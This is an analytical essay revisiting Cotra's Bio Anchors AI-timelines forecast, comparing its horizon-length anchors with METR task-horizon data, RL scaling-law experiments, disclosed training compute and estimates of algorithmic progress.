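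It seems most likely that pretraining supplied most of the component skills, and that a comparatively small number of long episodes taught models to combine them on tasks where software can check the result. This would also explain why progress is uneven. Sourbut expects practice in software and mathematics to transfer poorly to medical discovery or robotics. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, observed that AI companies were still teaching models skills such as using a web browser or Excel one at a time, which they would not need to do if models learned as people do. Models learned longer tasks without the quick general learning that Cotra had thought a transformative model would need.

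### How Cotra revised her view

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, dropped that requirement for the first transformative models. She now thought they would only need to automate most of machine learning research and engineering, because faster AI research would soon produce models that could do the rest. An inefficiently trained coding model might manage that while working close to its training data. Programming suits short-horizon training because there is so much code to learn from and most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the code, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation behind it. Cotra's change of view did not depend on meta-learning needing less compute than she had thought, for which she had seen little evidence. Language models could pick up a translation task from two examples, but she did not count this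 as learning a new skill, because any bilingual person could do the same immediately.

She also gave significant weight to an effective horizon of about one subjective second, the horizon of a plain language model, compared with a median of 32 seconds for her short anchor. She wrote that such a model would probably still need RL, but with many orders of magnitude less data than pretraining. Developers later trained models this way, as measured by the number of data points. Her probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, and her median date moved from about 2050 to about 2040, mainly because she had lowered the bar for "transformative".

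In 2026 Cotra went further and questioned whether many long tasks really have to be done as a whole. Several people cannot usefully share an hour of debugging, but teams nearly always divide projects that take years. A mathematician's year of work on a single conjecture might be one of the few exceptions. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could plan and assign work for others to do, and together they might make progress on projects of any size. She doubted that this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. In that case, the longest task a model had to learn as a whole would still be only two months long, much shorter than the multi-year episodes she had pictured in 2020.

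## Whether training cost has grown with horizon length

In Cotra's formula, doubling the effective horizon length doubles the compute needed for training. If models had learned longer tasks by training on equally long horizons, their training compute should have risen in proportion.

### METR's readings on the anchors' scale

The longest time horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 was 27 hours, or about 97,000 seconds. That is within Cotra's medium range of 1,000 to 1,000,000 seconds and about three times its median. Measurement error probably doesn't move it out of that range. Applying ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 in either direction gives 12 to 62 hours, and Cotra quoted an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Both intervals are entirely within the medium range. Dividing 27 hours by Naam's largest ratio between METR-style horizons and work inside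 AI companies would give about 40 minutes, which is still above the range's minimum of 17 minutes. This comparison is rough because his ratio is for 80% success and the 27 hours are for 50%. At November's rate of growth, task length would pass the top of the range, about seven working weeks, near the end of 2027.

Leaving the short range was a smaller achievement than it sounds, because the 17-minute boundary falls between two and 30 minutes, where Fithian found that longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI.

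In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander concluded that METR's results rule out the "seconds" anchor. He seems to reason that models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and this has not been enough. He also thought a horizon of years unlikely, because people can split most long projects into shorter tasks. He suggested that many AI lab employees probably stay less than a year and still do valuable work. The AI Futures Project guessed that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months to seriously speed up its own development. Alexander reckoned that if this is the necessary horizon, all three anchors were off by at least a factor of ten.

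The anchors describe how a model is trained, not which tasks it can do. If skills learned from quick feedback transfer to much longer tasks, as Cotra allowed, the effective horizon stays short however long the tasks become. People show this kind of transfer when they plan for outcomes more than a generation away. To rule out the short-horizon anchor, someone would have to train a model with roughly the computation it calls for, a median of 1e31 FLOP with 2020 methods, and find that the model fell short. No developer has used close to that much.

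### An experiment with handwritten digits

Three OpenAI researchers, Hilton, Tang and Schulman, ran the most direct test of the formula in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023). They trained networks by RL to label handwritten digits. At each step the network saw one digit and earned a reward of 1 for the right label. Although this feedback was immediate, the researchers could make the learning algorithm treat it as delayed by changing the horizon, h. With a horizon of 1, the algorithm credited each reward only to the guess that earned it. With longer horizons, up to 256, it also credited earlier guesses, giving less credit to older ones.

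They then counted how many digits a network had to be trained on before its error rate fell to 1%. This number was approximately a constant plus a term proportional to the horizon length, h. Suppose, for illustration, that the constant is 100 times the data that each step of horizon adds. Lengthening the horizon from 1 step to 10 would then increase the data needed by only about 9%, whereas strict proportionality would multiply it by ten. Lengthening it from 1,000 steps to 10,000 would multiply the data by about nine.

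The explanation lies in the gradient, the estimate of which way to adjust the network's parameters. Hilton and colleagues derived an approximate expression for its variance, or noise:

Σ + Π × (h + 1/h − 2)

Σ is the task's own noise, and Π is the noise from crediting the wrong guesses. Neither depends on h. When h is 1, the bracket is zero and only Σ remains. When h is 256, the algorithm scores each guess using hundreds of rewards, nearly all of them unrelated to that guess. Averaging over twice as many examples cancels out a doubling of the noise, so the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the noise.

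The measurements fitted this prediction well, though less so for short horizons and large networks. At very short horizons, increasing h reduced the data needed, which Hilton and colleagues suspected was a sign of poorly tuned settings.

The result partly supports Cotra's formula. Her effective horizon length covers noise and rare rewards as well as delay, whereas Hilton and colleagues varied only how far ahead the algorithm looked. They found that this factor behaves as she assumed only once its effect outweighs the constant, and they did not know whether that happens in realistic tasks.

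Their experiment also leaves out much of what makes long tasks hard. The digits are chosen at random, so the network's guesses don't affect what it sees next. It doesn't have to explore to find out what earns a reward, and rewards are never long delayed. Long-horizon tasks with these difficulties could require considerably more training than the digit task suggests.

Differences between real tasks can be much larger. Hilton and colleagues estimated that, for compute-efficient training, a network of a given size needs about 2,000 times as much training on one-against-one Dota 2 as on the digit task with h = 1. They thought a longer horizon was a plausible cause, but Dota 2 differs from labelling digits in many other ways, so how much of the difference comes from the horizon is unknown.

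A larger study from Google DeepMind has not settled the matter. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents on two video games, StarPilot and Craftax, and used small training runs to predict the results of runs with up to 100 times as much computation. The predictions were fairly good. In the largest runs, the agents fell short of them by the equivalent of 11 percentage points in win rate.

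Zheng and colleagues did not test different horizons, but one of their findings bears on another part of Cotra's formula, the assumption that a single law describes how data needs grow with model size. In Craftax, a smaller model briefly overtook a larger one as the compute budget rose. The agents were learning to find a dungeon's entrance, which earned more reward, and giving up fighting, which they no longer needed. Swapping one skill for another takes no extra capacity, so the smaller model benefited from seeing more data for the same compute. Zheng and colleagues doubt that one law covers every RL problem.

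### What a 27-hour horizon should have cost

AI companies usually keep their training computation secret. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 1e26 FLOP to train. That figure includes RL, according to a LessWrong user in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). GPT-3 took about 1e23 FLOP in 2020, so the increase for these models is at most about a thousandfold. Over the same period, the length of the tasks that the best models could do grew from less than a minute to as much as 27 hours, or more than 1,600-fold. Task length seems to have grown faster than training computation, even without subtracting the computation that went into making models larger.

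Cotra's formula gives a sharper comparison, though only an illustrative one because it needs a parameter count. Assume 1e11 parameters and 30 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, which is about her ratio, and use the values of K and α from her worked example. If a model had to train with a 27-hour effective horizon, the cost would be

3e12 × 97,000 × 1,700 × (1e11)^0.8 ≈ 3e29 FLOP

This is about 3,000 times Anthropic's figure. Under the same formula, 1e26 FLOP is enough to train a model with a horizon of at most 31 seconds, almost exactly the median horizon of the short anchor.

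The formula describes 2020 methods, so its result of 31 seconds doesn't establish that the effective horizon stayed short. Alexander uses an Epoch AI estimate that algorithmic progress makes training about three times as efficient each year. Over six years that is a factor of 729, which raises 31 seconds to about six hours. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the rate at about sixfold a year, which gives 17 days. A rate of about 3.8 would give 27 hours. The two published estimates fall on either side of that rate, so the data can't be used to distinguish short horizons from better algorithms.

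The parameter count matters about as much. In this calculation, training compute rises with the 1.8th power of model size, so with the same compute, a model ten times larger can be trained only at a horizon about a sixtieth as long. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters (those used for each token). The table gives the longest horizon at which a model could be trained with 1e26 FLOP.

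| Parameters | 2020 methods | After six years at 3x | After six years at 6x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1e10 | 33 minutes | 17 days | 2.9 years |
| 1e11 | 31 seconds | 6 hours | 17 days |
| 4.5e11 (Nesov's guess) | 2 seconds | 25 minutes | 27 hours |
| 1e12 | half a second | 6 minutes | 6 hours |

The exact match with METR's reading in the third row is a coincidence. Nesov also pointed out that Kaplan's wording does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models used more than 1e26 FLOP. If the model with the 27-hour reading used three times as much, every entry in the table would triple.

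Compounding an annual rate over six years is also questionable. Tom Davidson, who published an updated version of Bio Anchors in 2023, discusses one reason in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). Many improvements do little for small training runs and much more for large ones. The total gain since 2020 therefore depends on the run's size, and a single factor such as 729 cannot be right for every row of the table.

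Even with better data on model sizes, it would be hard to tell a shorter horizon from algorithmic progress, because shortening the horizon is itself a kind of algorithmic progress. If rewarding each step of a task cuts the computation needed by a factor of 100, an economist of AI would call this a hundredfold gain in efficiency, but in Cotra's formula it would be a fall in H. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes many of the recent gains in capability to better algorithms, which fits either description. Separating the two would require knowing how much less computation the same long-horizon training takes now than in 2020, and no published estimate measures this.

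The same adjustment shows how far the short anchor is from being tested. Six years of progress at threefold a year reduces its median from 1e31 to about 1e28 FLOP, still a hundred times Anthropic's figure. At sixfold a year, it falls to 2e26, which the largest current models may be approaching. But it is unclear whether the original estimate reflects the state of the field in 2020. In a comment that Alexander quotes in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph observed that Cotra's allowance for human designs being worse than the brain rested on comparisons, such as dialysis machines with kidneys, most of which had little to do with the state of machine learning and would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later. Adjusting the result for progress since 2020 may therefore count some improvement twice, or apply that progress to a starting point that nobody measured.

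### The price of learning a new video game

One of Cotra's estimates is within developers' reach. In her worked example, training a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person takes 2e25 FLOP. (With the misprinted parameter count, it would take 4e26, well above what most Claude models used.) She used the estimate to explain why nobody had shown such a model by 2020. Training it would have cost $200 million, far too much for something with little commercial value.

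The leading companies can now do training runs of 2e25 FLOP, and their models have some of the ability needed to learn games as people do, but the evidence so far is not encouraging. Claude's trouble with Pokémon is one example. Agents that learn a game from scratch are even slower. Zheng and colleagues trained an agent that set a Craftax record of 54.0%, up from 20.6%, after playing 135 billion frames. Hilton and colleagues estimated that even an infinitely large network would need to play Dota 2 100 to 1,000 times as much as a person.

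None of these cases properly tests Cotra's estimate, which was of the computation needed for meta-learning across a wide variety of games. The Craftax and Dota agents each practiced one game, and started without the knowledge of objects and movement that people bring with them. Claude had that kind of knowledge from pretraining, but its developers used most of their computation to train other skills. Its failures could mean that meta-learning takes a lot of computation, or just that its developers did little to train that skill.

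ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games that come without instructions, is closer to what she had in mind because an agent has to work out the rules by playing. But a low score would give little evidence about how much compute it would take to train a model specifically for this skill. A high score from a model that had hardly practiced on games would be more informative, because it would suggest that short-horizon training can provide much of the ability to learn.

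A dedicated attempt to train a fast learner would be a much better test, and it might now take relatively little compute. With threefold annual progress since 2020, the estimate falls to about 3e22 FLOP, less than GPT-3's training took. If a serious attempt with many times that much compute failed, that would be evidence against either the formula or the assumed rate of progress.

### How much the horizon moves the date

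Alexander argues that horizon length made little difference to Cotra's forecast. He says the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would hardly change the result. He blames the late date mostly on her estimate of algorithmic progress, which was about 30% a year when the actual rate turned out to be about 200%. His figures come from John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's model. They imply that effective computation, which combines the amount of computation with how efficiently it is used, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

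He is right about the average, but an average can stay the same because large errors in opposite directions offset each other. Its stability therefore doesn't show how much the date would move if we learned the true horizon. The medians of the short and long anchors are seven orders of magnitude apart. Closing that gap takes about 13 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and about seven years at 10.7-fold growth.

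To compare the two influences, we can assume that effective computation grows at a constant rate from GPT-3's 1e23 FLOP in 2020 and calculate when it reaches each anchor's median.

| Anchor | Median training FLOP | At 3.6x a year | At 10.7x a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 1e31 | 2034 | 2028 |
| Medium | 3e34 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long | 1e38 | 2047 | 2035 |

Growth will not stay constant, so only the gaps between the dates are very informative. Moving from the slower rate to the faster one brings the medium anchor's date forward by about nine years, and correcting algorithmic progress alone accounts for about eight. At the slower rate, the short anchor's date is 13 years earlier than the long anchor's. Under the 2020 assumptions, horizon length could therefore matter at least as much as algorithmic progress. Cotra used three anchors to reflect her uncertainty about the horizon, but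 for algorithmic progress she relied mainly on one paper about image classifiers and said she had done very little research.

Faster growth has since reduced the effect of horizon length by almost half. The short and long anchors are still seven years apart, which is a large difference for anyone planning around a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.
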